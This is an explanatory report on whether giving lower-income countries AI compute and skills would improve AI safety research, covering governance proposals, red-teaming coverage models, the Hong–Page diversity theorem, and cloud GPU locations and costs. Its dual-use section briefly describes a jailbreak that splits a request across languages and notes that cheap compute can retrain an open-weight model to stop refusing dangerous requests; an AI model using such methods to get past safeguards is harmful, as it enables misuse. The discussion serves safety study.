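# Access to AI Computing and Skills for Safety Research in Lower-Income Countries

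## The case for wider participation and what it claims

AI safety research studies how AI systems cause harm and how to prevent it. It requires processing power, known as compute, as well as AI models to examine and people who know how to examine them. The companies that build the most capable models are in a handful of countries, mainly the United States and China. Some companies, United Nations bodies and research institutes argue that if people elsewhere could do more of this research, AI would be safer and national AI rules would be easier to make compatible. They mainly mean people in lower-income countries, those the World Bank classifies as low- or middle-income, which range from Malawi to Brazil. That classification has long included China, but the argument is not about China.

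Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) is among the fullest statements of the case for wider participation. It opens with Microsoft's chapter on how countries should govern AI together, followed by outside specialists' studies of older international bodies. Microsoft sets three goals: managing severe risks that cross borders, "regulatory interoperability" and "inclusive progress". Regulatory interoperability means that a developer can use shared standards, tests or evidence to meet different countries' rules. Inclusive progress means broad access to the benefits of AI and a role for people everywhere in developing it.

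Microsoft links these last two goals by calling access to technology and training an enabler of interoperability. It argues that as more people become familiar with AI, the range of ideas about responsible practice widens and more people help define it. Those people have to work on AI all over the world, and "that broad community needs foundational AI skills to contribute to AI safety practices". Microsoft adds that access to infrastructure and models would speed up work on common ways of evaluating risk, and that skills would better prepare countries to apply consistent safeguards. It cites no studies for these claims. It also says access should be "appropriate", since the most capable models may need careful release.

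Microsoft sells cloud computing and AI services, so it stands to gain from the conclusion in two ways. More people with AI skills means more customers, and compatible rules cost a multinational less to follow, a saving that Microsoft lists among the benefits. Microsoft also reports in its chapter that it had announced over $17.5 billion of new AI and cloud infrastructure in Australia, the UK, Europe and Japan. The list includes no country in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. None of this counts against the argument, but it is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

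### CERN and the IAEA as models

Microsoft points to two existing organisations as models for providing access. One is CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, which began in 1954 because no single European country could afford accelerators on the American scale. Twelve states founded it, and by early 2024 it had 23 members, all European except Israel. Each pays in cash according to its net national income over the previous three years, with a ceiling on what the largest contributors pay. CERN builds and runs the machines, more than 13,000 physicists from around the world use them, and its convention requires it to publish the results. In an AI version, governments would jointly pay for a large computing centre, and researchers from the member states would book time on it.

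Fees that follow income make membership affordable, but CERN is not a scheme for poorer countries. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, the physicist who wrote the CERN chapter for Microsoft, writes that recommendations from its finance committee need the support of members who together pay 70% of the contributions. Associate members pay but have no vote. The physicists who use CERN are already trained and have laboratories at home, where they build many of the detector parts. CERN's model therefore addresses a shortage of machines among people who already have the skills. Safety researchers in lower-income countries may or may not be in that situation. Llewellyn Smith also mentions a precedent outside Europe, a Middle Eastern research facility called SESAME, which UNESCO helped to bring together and whose members include Iran, Israel and Palestine.

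The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, gives states without nuclear weapons technical help with the peaceful use of nuclear technology in return for checks known as safeguards. These states declare what nuclear material they hold and where, and the agency verifies this with inspections, seals and cameras. Members pay roughly in line with their gross domestic product, with large discounts for developing countries, and richer members add voluntary contributions. By September 2023 the agency had 178 members. Trevor Findlay, who wrote the IAEA chapter for Microsoft, thinks such a bargain between developed and developing countries can decide whether a new international regime succeeds. For AI, the equivalent might be compute and training for governments that accept common safety rules.

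This bargain differs from the mechanism in the company's argument. States accepted inspectors in return for something, not because nuclear training had changed their ideas about good practice, and since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has made safeguards compulsory for members without nuclear weapons. If countries came to agree on AI rules in this way, it would be because of the terms of the deal, with skills offered in return. Findlay also advises against copying the agency's permanent division into haves and have-nots, since the treaty does not oblige its five recognised nuclear powers to accept the same safeguards.

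### Other versions of the argument

The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI reached similar recommendations through a different process. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, the body's 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity. One of them was Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, so the two sets of recommendations are not fully independent.

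The United Nations report *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) begins with which countries take part in AI governance. It found that seven countries were party to all seven of the non-UN international AI initiatives it examined, while 118 were party to none. It proposes a network of centres that would share trainers, compute and data, and a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". It also suggests a "distributed-CERN", with its computing spread over many countries.

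The United Nations advisory body held that safety standards cover a wider range of risks when people from different cultures help write them. It expected shared funding to give countries with different approaches to regulation an incentive to develop common templates, which is closer to the IAEA's bargain than to Microsoft's reasoning about skills. It was also more cautious about hardware, writing that compute has no value without talent and data, and that the fund could not guarantee resources that even the wealthiest countries struggle to get.

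UN member states took up part of this programme in September 2024, when they adopted the Global Digital Compact and committed to building AI capacity, particularly in developing countries (Sengupta, 2026, *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*). They left the funding for later, and a follow-up UN report sets out voluntary financing options that could add to other support while public budgets are tight.

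The declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) makes a weaker claim. Ninety countries endorsed it, including the United States, China and Russia, as did the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. They want affordable access so that every country can "develop, adopt and deploy AI for the benefit of their citizens". A separate passage on security and trust mentions a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice. The endorsers never say that wider access would make AI safer or bring national rules closer together. Both the Commons and the summit's charter on access are voluntary. The summit is good evidence that governments want AI resources, but it offers little support for the argument about safety.

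The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Voice and Access in AI* covers both having a say in global AI governance and having the means to build and use AI. The barriers it lists include a shortage of computing hardware, training data centred on English, and the uneven spread of talent. It also looks for remedies that the countries with the most advanced AI could accept, given their security and commercial concerns.

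### What a small safety study needs

Researchers mostly train and run AI models on GPUs, specialised chips that carry out many calculations at once. The usual unit for pricing compute is the GPU-hour, the use of one GPU for one hour. Researchers can get access to models in two main ways. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its learned parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify it. With API access, the model stays on the provider's computers. The researcher sends it inputs over the internet and sees only its outputs, on terms the provider sets. Either kind of access can be enough for a safety evaluation, a structured test of whether an AI system behaves harmfully or has dangerous abilities.

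Suppose a researcher at a Kenyan university wants to know whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests as reliably in Swahili as in English. The researcher writes 200 requests that a safe system should refuse, such as how to forge a prescription, and two Swahili speakers translate them and check each other's versions. The chatbot uses an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, which take up about 16 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on a single good GPU. Running all 400 requests in both languages takes a few GPU-hours at most. Two bilingual reviewers then independently mark each answer as a refusal or not, and settle their disagreements afterwards.

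If the model refuses 190 of the 200 English requests (95%) and 150 of the 200 Swahili ones (75%), the gap is 20 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Clumsy translation could still explain the gap, so a careful researcher would reword the Swahili requests that the model did not refuse and try them again before reporting the problem to the developer.

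Nearly all the cost of this study is skilled people's time. In a follow-up, most of the cost could be computing, because retraining the model to close the gap and checking that this did no damage elsewhere would take far more GPU-hours. Retraining would also usually require access to the model's parameters. A researcher with only API access could run the first test but would depend on the provider for any retraining.

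Governments do such testing on a larger scale through AI safety institutes, which test advanced systems and develop test methods. Britain set up the first in November 2023. Ten governments and offices launched an International Network of these institutes in 2024, and in late 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Kenya is the only lower-income country among the members that Sengupta lists. India, which announced its own institute in January 2025 to work with Indian datasets, is not on the list.

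### Three links to test

The full argument holds only if resources lead to participation in safety research, participation improves safety practice, and shared skills make national rules interoperable. Any one of these claims could be true even if the others were false. The United Nations advisory body also called levelling the playing field partly a question of fairness, and fairness would remain a reason to widen access even if doing so did nothing for safety.

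Programmes tend to count what they hand out, which makes it hard to establish whether resources lead to participation. Microsoft reports that its skills initiative had reached more than 80 million people, but that figure does not show how many of them went on to examine an AI system for faults. A better study would compare people who received compute or training with similar applicants who did not, and count how many in each group were doing safety research some years later. Choosing recipients by lottery would give the cleanest comparison. Surveys in which researchers name compute as their main obstacle are useful but weaker evidence, because the shortage people notice may not be the binding constraint, meaning the one whose removal would raise output most. In the Swahili study, that constraint might well be the lack of a salary. If donated machines stood idle or trained researchers left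 for commercial work, that would be evidence against a link between resources and participation.

Wider participation improves safety practice only if newcomers find something that existing teams would have missed and somebody in a position to act on it does so. A clear example would be a developer retraining a model because of the Swahili result. A more informative test would give a local team and an established laboratory equal budgets to look for failures in the same model. If the laboratory did as well by translating its English tests, the argument for broad participation would support only hiring translators. Much also depends on who has design authority, the power to decide what an evaluation tests and how to score the results. People who only label answers to questions that someone else has chosen have little chance to change the practice. Any gain also has to outweigh the risk that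 wider access spreads dangerous abilities.

An example in Microsoft's own chapter complicates its claim about shared skills and national rules. The chapter notes that in 2024 the US government required developers to notify it of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, while the EU set its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10^25, ten times lower. Neither lacked experts, so having the skills does not guarantee compatible rules, although a lack of skills might still keep countries from adopting them.

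The closest thing to supporting evidence in the same volume is a case from aviation. The US regulator had downgraded Mexico's air-safety rating, which prevented Mexican airlines from adding routes to the United States. The regulator gave Mexico's aviation authority technical help in meeting international standards and restored the rating in September 2023. Expertise therefore helped a middle-income country comply with an existing standard, but the country also had a strong commercial reason to comply. A convincing study of AI rules would have to separate the effects of skills and trade incentives. It could compare countries with similar trade incentives, only some of whose regulators had received training, and check which later accepted foreign tests or certificates. If the untrained regulators accepted them just as often, trade would be a more likely cause than skills.

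## Reasons to expect more participants to help, and reasons for doubt

The most direct reason to expect wider participation to make AI safer is that a tester from a different background may find problems that several more of the usual testers would miss. People who test AI systems look for failures that they can imagine and would recognise, and those with similar training, languages and lives tend to imagine the same ones. This argument applies best to red-teaming, in which people attack a model to see what harmful behaviour they can provoke.

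Red-teaming researchers seem to share a background. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) draws on interviews with 22 of them, none of whom reported working on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science. One was working abroad and struggled to judge whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law was different in their home country.

For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students or graduates of South Korean universities outside Seoul, a group that often meets prejudice from employers. The participants drew on their own experience of that prejudice to try to provoke chatbots into repeating it. All of them belonged to the stereotyped group, so the study cannot show what outsiders would have found in the same time. South Korea is also a high-income country.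 Kim and colleagues cite earlier research that compared groups more directly. In one case, members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. In another, medical professionals found clinical risks that technical teams had overlooked.

### A worked example

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a chatbot has 100 failures. English-speaking teams can see 80 of them, and only local teams, say in Kenya, can see the other 20. Each team finds a random half of what it can see, regardless of what other teams have found. Together, n English-speaking teams find 80 × (1 − 0.5^n) failures: 40 for one team, 60 for two, 70 for three and 75 for four. A fifth English-speaking team adds only 2.5, while a first local team adds 10.

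A local team is not always the better choice. A first local team finds 10 new failures, while a second English-speaking team finds 20 and a third finds 10. The case for local teams is therefore strongest for systems that English-speaking teams have already tested thoroughly.

It also depends on the size of the hidden group, the failures that only local teams can see. Once four English-speaking teams have done their work, local teams come out ahead if that group makes up about 6% of all failures or more:

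| Hidden failures out of 100 | Added by a fifth English-speaking team | Added by a first local team |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 20 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 40 | 1.9 | 20 |

Which team is worth more depends on how severe the failures are. If the 20 hidden failures did a quarter as much harm on average as the other 80, the local team would be worth no more than the fifth English-speaking one. If they did three times as much harm, the local team would be worth 12 times as much as the fifth English-speaking one.

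The share of failures that get fixed matters too. Suppose the developer fixes 80% of the failures that English-speaking teams report but only 20% of those that local teams report. Adding either team then leads to two fixes, so the local team no longer has an advantage. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) accepts that organisations need not address every risk that testers identify. In an interview for *Organization Matters* (2025), a tester recalled that others in the organisation, who wanted the defending team to win, had angrily ordered the attackers to stop.

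Real teams' findings probably overlap more than the example assumes, because some failures are easy enough for everyone to find. In the extreme case, all the English-speaking teams find the same 40 failures, and every team after the first adds nothing. Software engineers have studied this problem for decades. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, showed that the benefit of combining techniques depends on how good each one is and how much their results depend on one another. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, review the related practice of building several versions of a program so that one can compensate for another's faults. They found clear evidence of some gain in reliability but no agreement on its size.

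The example favors new teams by assuming they are as skilled as experienced ones. A novice local team that found a tenth of the failures it could see would add two, fewer than the fifth English-speaking team. Training and compute that raised its success rate to a half would add eight more. Access to both could therefore improve safety, if the hidden failures exist.

The number of undocumented harms is the hardest figure to provide. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* argues that disinformation campaigns, biometric surveillance and exploitative data-labelling disproportionately harm developing countries, and that few people document them. Some of these harms come from how people use AI or produce its training data, so testing a model would not reveal them.

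The assumption that only local teams can see the hidden failures may also be too strong. The Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, notes that harms identified in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia may also be common among marginalised communities in Europe and North America. Brookings' *A new writing series re-envisioning AI safety through global majority perspectives* also places overlooked communities in both rich and poorer countries. A developer might find some of the hidden failures by hiring translators or testers closer to home. If these people could see 15 of the 20 hidden failures, only five would remain that a local team alone could see. The local team would find 2.5 of those, the same number that a fifth English-speaking team adds.

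### The Hong–Page theorem

Advocates of diverse teams often claim that a varied group can beat a group of the best individuals. They usually cite Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. Hong and Page imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 capable applicants and has to choose between 20 of the top scorers and 20 people picked at random. They argue that, under certain conditions, it should choose the random group.

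In their model every possible solution x has a value V(x), and one solution is the best. A problem solver is a rule φ that leads from any starting solution x to a stopping point φ(x), where that solver is stuck. A solver's ability is the average value of these stopping points. In the simplest version of teamwork, members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can find an improvement. Hong and Page assume that:

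- no solver ever makes a solution worse, and solvers cannot improve on their own stopping points;
- no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point;
- for every solution except the best, at least one solver in the pool can find an improvement;
- a single solver has the highest ability.

They then prove that, with probability one, there are numbers N1 and N, with N larger, for which N1 randomly drawn solvers outperform the best N1 out of N randomly drawn solvers. A large enough random group will contain every kind of solver, so it never gets stuck before reaching the best solution. The top N1 from a much larger draw will all be copies of the single best solver, who sometimes gets stuck.

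Romaniega (2023), a critic of the theorem, gives a small example in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*. Four solutions, a, b, c and d, are worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. One solver can turn a into b and c into d, but cannot improve b. Another can only turn b into c. The first solver has the higher average result across the four starting points, 0.75 against 0.69, yet any number of copies of it starting from a will stop at b. The two solvers together can get from a to b to c to d.

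Hong and Page also ran a simulation with 2,000 points in a ring, each given a random value between 0 and 100. They defined each solver by three step lengths of up to 12 points. Over 50 trials, groups of ten random solvers scored 94.53 on average, and groups of the ten best scored 92.56. In a representative run the best individual scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so a randomly chosen solver was at most three points worse than the best. With groups of 20, the random groups' lead fell from about two points to about one.

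In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson showed in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem is false as Hong and Page stated it. In her counterexample, two solutions have equal value, and solvers can move between them without finding a better one. This technically satisfies the diversity assumption, but the group does no better than its best member. The theorem holds if no two solutions have equal value.

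Thompson argued that the repaired version is trivial because it compares a group containing every kind of solver with copies of a single one. She imagined six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly pick all six at least once, while the best 50 from 10,000 rolls will almost certainly be copies of the same solver. Real hiring differs because an employer cannot hire the same applicant more than once.

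Thompson also reproduced the simulation and built groups that scored as high as possible on Hong and Page's own measure of diversity. These groups did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She concluded that the simulation illustrates the benefits of randomness and has nothing to do with diversity.

In *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, Kuehn (2017) replied that her criticisms were incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, and that she did not appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. Kuehn did see value in her point about randomness, which Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) tested in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*. In their simulation runs, random groups beat the best performers 97.6% of the time, but groups designed to include as many different step lengths as possible did better still. Hong and Page's measure did not capture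 this benefit of covering more of the available methods because it compares step lengths position by position, so it can count two solvers with the same three steps in a different order as completely different.

Grim and colleagues objected that, on a ring of random values, success on one problem doesn't predict success on the next, so the "best" solvers are merely lucky. When they gave neighbouring points similar values, skill began to carry over between problems, and groups of the best performers did better than random groups, though only slightly (0.760 against 0.756 at one setting). Random groups did better again when solvers had a wider choice of step lengths. Romaniega changed the assumptions in another way, for instance by removing the copies, and proved an opposite theorem in which ability matters more than diversity, while still treating diversity as important.

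### What survives for safety research

Hong and Page's theorem models differences in method, so it does not show that adding testers from Malawi or Brazil would make AI safer. They also warned that groups with varied identities often have more conflict and more trouble communicating. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* argues that people value different kinds of diversity for different reasons, and that mixing them up leads to unjustified conclusions. For example, a fairness argument for including newcomers is not evidence that they use different methods.

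The model also assumes that everybody agrees on how good each solution is. Testers from different countries may well disagree about what counts as harm, and those disagreements are part of what wider participation could contribute. The researcher with the cannabis prompts needed somebody who knew the local law, and another search method would not have helped. In the model, no participant can make things worse, but in practice an untrained tester can waste a developer's time with false alarms. This risk fits Microsoft's emphasis on skills better than a case for simply adding more people.

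The argument that more participants will cover more possibilities still holds, and for red-teaming it does not depend on the theorem. A developer can use every failure that any team finds, so the teams never have to agree on a single answer. Most advocates of participation also want to add people to the field, not replace its experts with a random selection, so they don't need the claim that diversity beats ability.

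In other safety work, skill probably carries over from one problem to the next, as Grim and colleagues found for some problems. Somebody who is good at designing training methods for one model is likely to be good at designing them for the next. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises supporting evidence from earlier research, in which diversity mattered more when groups estimated quantities, while ability tended to matter more in hard technical or mathematical problems. Wider participation should therefore help more with finding and judging harms than with inventing ways to prevent them.

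### Dual use

The skills and compute needed for safety research can also be used for misuse or to speed up the development of more capable AI. Someone who can trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison may report the flaw or exploit it. Flaws in one language can also matter in places where few people speak it. A researcher interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* described attacking a model by splitting a sentence into phrases in different languages. Anyone with translation software could copy this attack, which makes such a flaw more important to find but also riskier to publish.

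The worry about faster development is easier to answer. A modern GPU performs roughly 10^15 calculations a second, so even at full speed a developer would need nearly three million GPU-hours to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 calculations. A grant of 1,000 GPU-hours would be ample for many small evaluations and would make no difference to the pace of development.

Misuse takes much less compute. A grant of that size could be enough to retrain a small open-weight model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The best reply is that anyone with a credit card can rent the same GPUs, so a programme adds danger only if it gives people something they could not easily get elsewhere. Many of the failures that local testers can best find, such as stereotypes or bad medical advice in Swahili, are also of little use to an attacker. Programmes can supervise more dangerous tests.

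Governments of the countries with the most advanced AI may still prefer to restrict access. *Voice and Access in AI* (2024), by Sumaya Nur Adan and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, assesses options for what it calls the Global AI Majority, mainly the people of Africa, Latin America, South and Southeast Asia and parts of Eastern Europe. These options range from countries building their own models to structured access to models already in use. The paper proposes interest alignment, participatory architecture and safety assurance as a compromise with the governments of leading AI countries. In a compute programme, for example, interest alignment might mean that recipients share the flaws they find with the countries that supply the chips. Participatory architecture might give recipients a vote on how the programme runs, and safety assurance might mean checking what they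 do with the compute.

This resembles the IAEA's bargain, but checking would be harder because nobody can seal or take back a skill or a downloaded model. The paper mostly recommends general near-term steps, such as better internet connections, national data infrastructure, AI education and stronger regional bodies. Over a year later, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues wrote in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (2025) that AI governance still lacked systematic mechanisms for sharing the benefits.

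### Opportunity cost and company control

Money for new teams could go to established ones instead. In the worked example, a first local team finds four times as many new failures as a fifth English-speaking team, so it would be better value if it cost less than four times as much. Compared with a second English-speaking team, it would be better value only if it cost less than half as much. The money could also fund work other than testing. If an established laboratory could use it to develop a training method that prevented 30 of the 100 failures, that would be worth more than either team.

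Advocates can reply that salaries are often lower in lower-income countries and that a trained team can test many models. New teams also have costs that established teams have already paid, such as equipment and training. Inviting a crowd to look for flaws is cheaper to set up. Software companies do this with bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws. But according to *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016), researchers have questioned the efficiency of these programmes on theoretical and empirical grounds.

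Testing can also harm the testers. Kim and colleagues found that their participants experienced stress and negative thoughts about their own group, although the work also gave them a sense of empowerment. The researchers had screened out seven applicants who showed possible symptoms of trauma. A programme that asks people to provoke abuse of their own community would need to budget for similar precautions.

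A more basic objection is that a few companies decide how safe their models are, so outsiders can find flaws but cannot make anyone fix them. In the worked example, this means a fix rate near zero. The objection is strong for closed models, because taking part in a company's tests gives outsiders no power over the result. But outsiders can still publish what they find, a regulator can demand changes, a health ministry can buy a different product, and local developers can retrain an open-weight model themselves. All of these require people in the country who can produce or judge the evidence, which is a reason to spread skills even if companies ignore their findings. The Carnegie Endowment stresses who has the power to raise the alarm and obtain redress. Where nobody local can do this, a regulator with legal powers might improve safety more than GPUs would.

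### What each view predicts

If the coverage argument is right, local teams will find serious failures that equally funded English-speaking teams with translators miss, and the first team from a new region will add more than another team from a region already represented. Applying Hong and Page's theorem to hiring leads to a bolder prediction, that a random group of competent testers will outperform an equal number of top scorers. If skill carries over between problems, the same few teams should instead perform best on one model after another, even in languages that are new to them.

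The objections also lead to predictions. If dual use is a serious problem, some people will misuse skills or compute that they got from a safety programme and could not have got elsewhere. If the opportunity cost is too high, established teams will prevent more harm per dollar than new ones, even after allowing for overlap in the established teams' work. If company control is the main obstacle, local testers will send developers accurate reports, but the next versions of the models will still fail the same tests.

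## Where AI computing is located and what it costs to use

A researcher who needs GPUs can buy them, get time on a university or government machine, or rent them from a cloud company. Renting is open to the most people. It is also the easiest option for outsiders to study, because cloud companies tell customers which chips they offer and where. Most of the evidence on where AI computing is located comes from counting those offers.

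### The Oxford counts

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) contains the first count of cloud regions where customers can rent AI chips. A cloud region is a cluster of connected data centres in one area. The count draws on the websites and customer interfaces of six leading cloud companies as of October 2023: Amazon, Microsoft and Google from the United States, and Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China. It lists all of their regions and which of Nvidia's main AI chips (GPUs) each one offered. The companies had 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered GPUs, including 27 in China and 22 in the United States.

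They then sorted countries by the best chip on offer, reasoning that newer chips are suitable for training large models, while the older V100 is mainly useful for running models that are already trained.

| Group | Best chip in any of the country's cloud regions | Countries in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 (launched in 2020) or H100 (2023) | 17, including the United States, China, India and Japan |
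| Compute South | V100 (2017) | 13, including Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico and South Africa |
| Compute Desert | No GPUs | All other countries |

These groups follow national income only roughly. India, which the World Bank classifies as lower-middle-income, is in the Compute North, although Lehdonvirta and colleagues write that the Desert contains all low-income and lower-middle-income countries. By the World Bank's classification at the time, ten lower-income countries besides China had a total of 15 regions with GPUs. Nine of the ten were upper-middle-income, and only India had GPUs newer than the V100.

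The second count covers the end of 2024 and adds three European companies, Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025), in *AI Compute Sovereignty*, used it to examine how much AI compute is on each country's territory, which countries' companies own the data centres, and which countries' companies supply the chips. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that 132 of the 225 regions counted had AI chips. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had chips good enough for training.

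A New York Times report from June 2025, republished by the NZ Herald, put the number of countries at 32, the figure people usually quote. The newspaper's totals for American, Chinese and European companies (87, 39 and 6) add up to the same 132 regions. The difference may depend on whether a territory such as Hong Kong counts as a country.

In the second count, Brazil was the only South American country with AI chips in a public cloud region, and South Africa was the only African one. The first count had also found GPUs in Argentina, Chile and Peru. The second count covered more companies, but that cannot explain why those three countries are missing from it. Either the cloud companies stopped offering GPUs there or the two counts treated some chips differently, so the change is not reliable evidence of a trend.

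The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, has since automated the method. According to the OECD's *AI compute*, its software queries seven companies' systems and updates the data regularly. It also records units smaller than regions and sorts chips into finer categories. The OECD puts the V100 in a middle tier of chips that can both run models and fine-tune them, which means training an existing model further. The follow-up to the Swahili study would need fine-tuning, so a country in the Compute South may be better equipped for small safety projects than the label suggests. However, some newer methods for speeding up language models do not work on the V100.

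### What the counts leave out

The biggest omission is the number of chips. A region with a handful of A100s counts the same as one with thousands, and cloud companies keep the numbers secret. None of the ten experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed could or would supply them, although they generally agreed that American regions probably had more of each chip. Counting chips would therefore probably make the gap look wider. Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* puts the combined share of Africa and Latin America at 3% of the world's AI computing capacity.

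The Oxford researchers also left out smaller cloud companies, governments' supercomputers and the private clusters of companies such as Meta, which said in 2024 that it was acquiring 340,000 A100s and H100s. The first count excluded Google's own AI chips too. A count of cloud regions also misses university hubs such as the one run by Nicolás Wolovick, a computer scientist in Córdoba, Argentina. It is one of the country's most advanced AI computing hubs, and it occupies a converted room full of ageing chips.

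Counts of all data centres overstate how much AI computing is available, because most data centres store files and run websites, which does not require GPUs. According to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026), the continent has more than 140 large commercial data centres, 64 of them in South Africa.

### The Africa Compute Tracker

*Take the Train* (Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues, 2025) tries to fill part of this gap with an online map of African supercomputers. The map uses public information from manufacturers, academic papers, governments and industry partnerships up to September 2025. It covers systems capable of more than 0.2 petaFLOPS (0.2 × 10^15 calculations a second) and shows each country's best type of GPU and highest computing capacity. Anyone can report a missing machine through a public form.

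Manouan and colleagues list five African systems, in Tunisia, Morocco, South Africa, Senegal and Côte d'Ivoire. Together these reach about 10 petaFLOPS, compared with the 32 they give for a single Nvidia server with eight H100s. That comparison exaggerates the gap because supercomputer centres usually report speed at the high numerical precision that weather models need, whereas Nvidia advertises its servers at the lower precision that AI models use. The paper lists a 2018 Nvidia server with 16 V100s at 2 petaFLOPS. By the same measure, Senegal's machine, which has 48 V100s, would reach 6 petaFLOPS, but the paper lists it at 0.54.

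The list is also out of date for Morocco. It lists the country's Toubkal machine at 3.15 petaFLOPS with no GPUs, but the operator later added 20 A100s and 12 H100s. Manouan and colleagues estimate in a footnote that these upgrades raised its capacity to about 60 petaFLOPS, several times the listed total for all five systems.

The tracker depends on what owners choose to publish, and a machine's capacity is little guide to who can use it or how long they have to wait. The tracker also misses ordinary desktop computers with gaming GPUs, which Manouan and colleagues say many researchers with small budgets rely on. A gaming GPU with 24 gigabytes of memory could hold the 16-gigabyte model in the Swahili study. A country that is blank on the map may therefore have enough hardware for some safety research.

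Cassava, a company founded by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa, plans to install up to 12,000 GPUs in several African countries, including South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya. All 12,000 running year-round would supply about 105 million GPU-hours. Cassava expected its programme to meet 10% to 20% of the region's demand, which would put total demand at 500 million GPU-hours a year or more. A coalition led by the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) documented demand of 7 million GPU-hours for training models. Cassava's figure is higher partly because it includes businesses that want to run AI services, but the estimates are too far apart to be a reliable measure of how much compute African researchers lack.

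### What an experiment costs

EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an H100 cost $2.74 per GPU-hour in mid-October 2026, based on an index of actual rentals from specialised GPU companies. The median advertised price was $3.53, a preliminary figure from 36 listings. The index is the better guide to what customers pay, though someone renting for a few hours may not get the same terms as a large customer.

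Suppose the first test in the Swahili study takes four GPU-hours, and the follow-up, in which the researcher retrains the model several times and checks each version, takes 200 GPU-hours, or about a day on eight GPUs. The table compares the costs with annual economic output per person, a rough stand-in for average income. In 2024, this was about $2,200 in Kenya and $86,000 in the United States, according to the World Bank.

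| Work | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 | Share of average income, Kenya | Share of average income, United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test | 4 | $11 | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| Retraining and checks | 200 | $548 | 25% | 0.6% |
| A larger project | 1,000 | $2,740 | 125% | 3% |

The first test is affordable almost anywhere. The follow-up costs three months of average Kenyan income, or nearly four at the advertised price. University researchers earn more than the average and few pay for experiments themselves, so the table overstates the personal burden. But a GPU-hour costs the same in dollars in both countries while salaries are lower in Kenya, so compute takes a larger share of a Kenyan research budget.

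Google's Colab service is a free alternative that offers older GPUs for a couple of hours a week. The UNDP's claim that only 5% of African AI talent has enough compute comes from an analysis in which the other 95% relied on Colab. At two hours a week, 200 GPU-hours would take almost two years, and longer in practice because the free chips are slower than an H100. The 16-gigabyte model would also fill the memory of the best free chip, so the researcher would have to use a compressed version.

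### Renting from abroad

Lehdonvirta and colleagues were mainly interested in regulation. Only governments with data centres on their territory can make developers submit models for an audit before training them there. Location matters less to researchers, because a GPU in Ireland is just as useful as a local one to someone in Nairobi who can rent it.

Their interviews suggest that much of the industry already works this way. Cloud companies keep their most powerful chips in a few places partly because developers elsewhere can usually send training jobs there with little loss of performance. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* gives three reasons location still matters: faster responses for AI services, local economic benefits, and government control over access and standards. Of these, only government control might determine whether a researcher can run an experiment, and only if a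 foreign government cuts off access.

Renting from abroad has obstacles too, and some researchers may be unable to do it at all because they have no way to pay. Cloud companies generally want an internationally accepted bank card. Manouan and colleagues cite World Bank data from 2021 in which an average of 4.2% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had a credit card. Many more use mobile money, which lets them pay by phone without a bank account, but few cloud companies accept it. The share of researchers who can pay is probably higher than 4.2%, since some debit cards work too and researchers are more likely than most people to have a bank account. But a student without a suitable card can't run even the $11 test unless a university or funder pays.

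Dollar pricing usually only reduces how much computing a project can buy. If a currency loses half its value against the dollar, a grant fixed in that currency buys 100 GPU-hours instead of 200. Nigeria and Ghana have had repeated devaluations. The effect is worse where businesses also struggle to get foreign currency, as some in Nigeria have, because a researcher may have enough local currency and still be unable to pay.

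Laws on where data may go can also stop some projects. Manouan and colleagues write that such laws often require organisations to store and process data within the country. A researcher testing a diagnostic system on hospital records might not be allowed to send those records to a foreign cloud. This is a strong argument for local machines, but it does not apply to the Swahili study, which uses requests the researcher made up.

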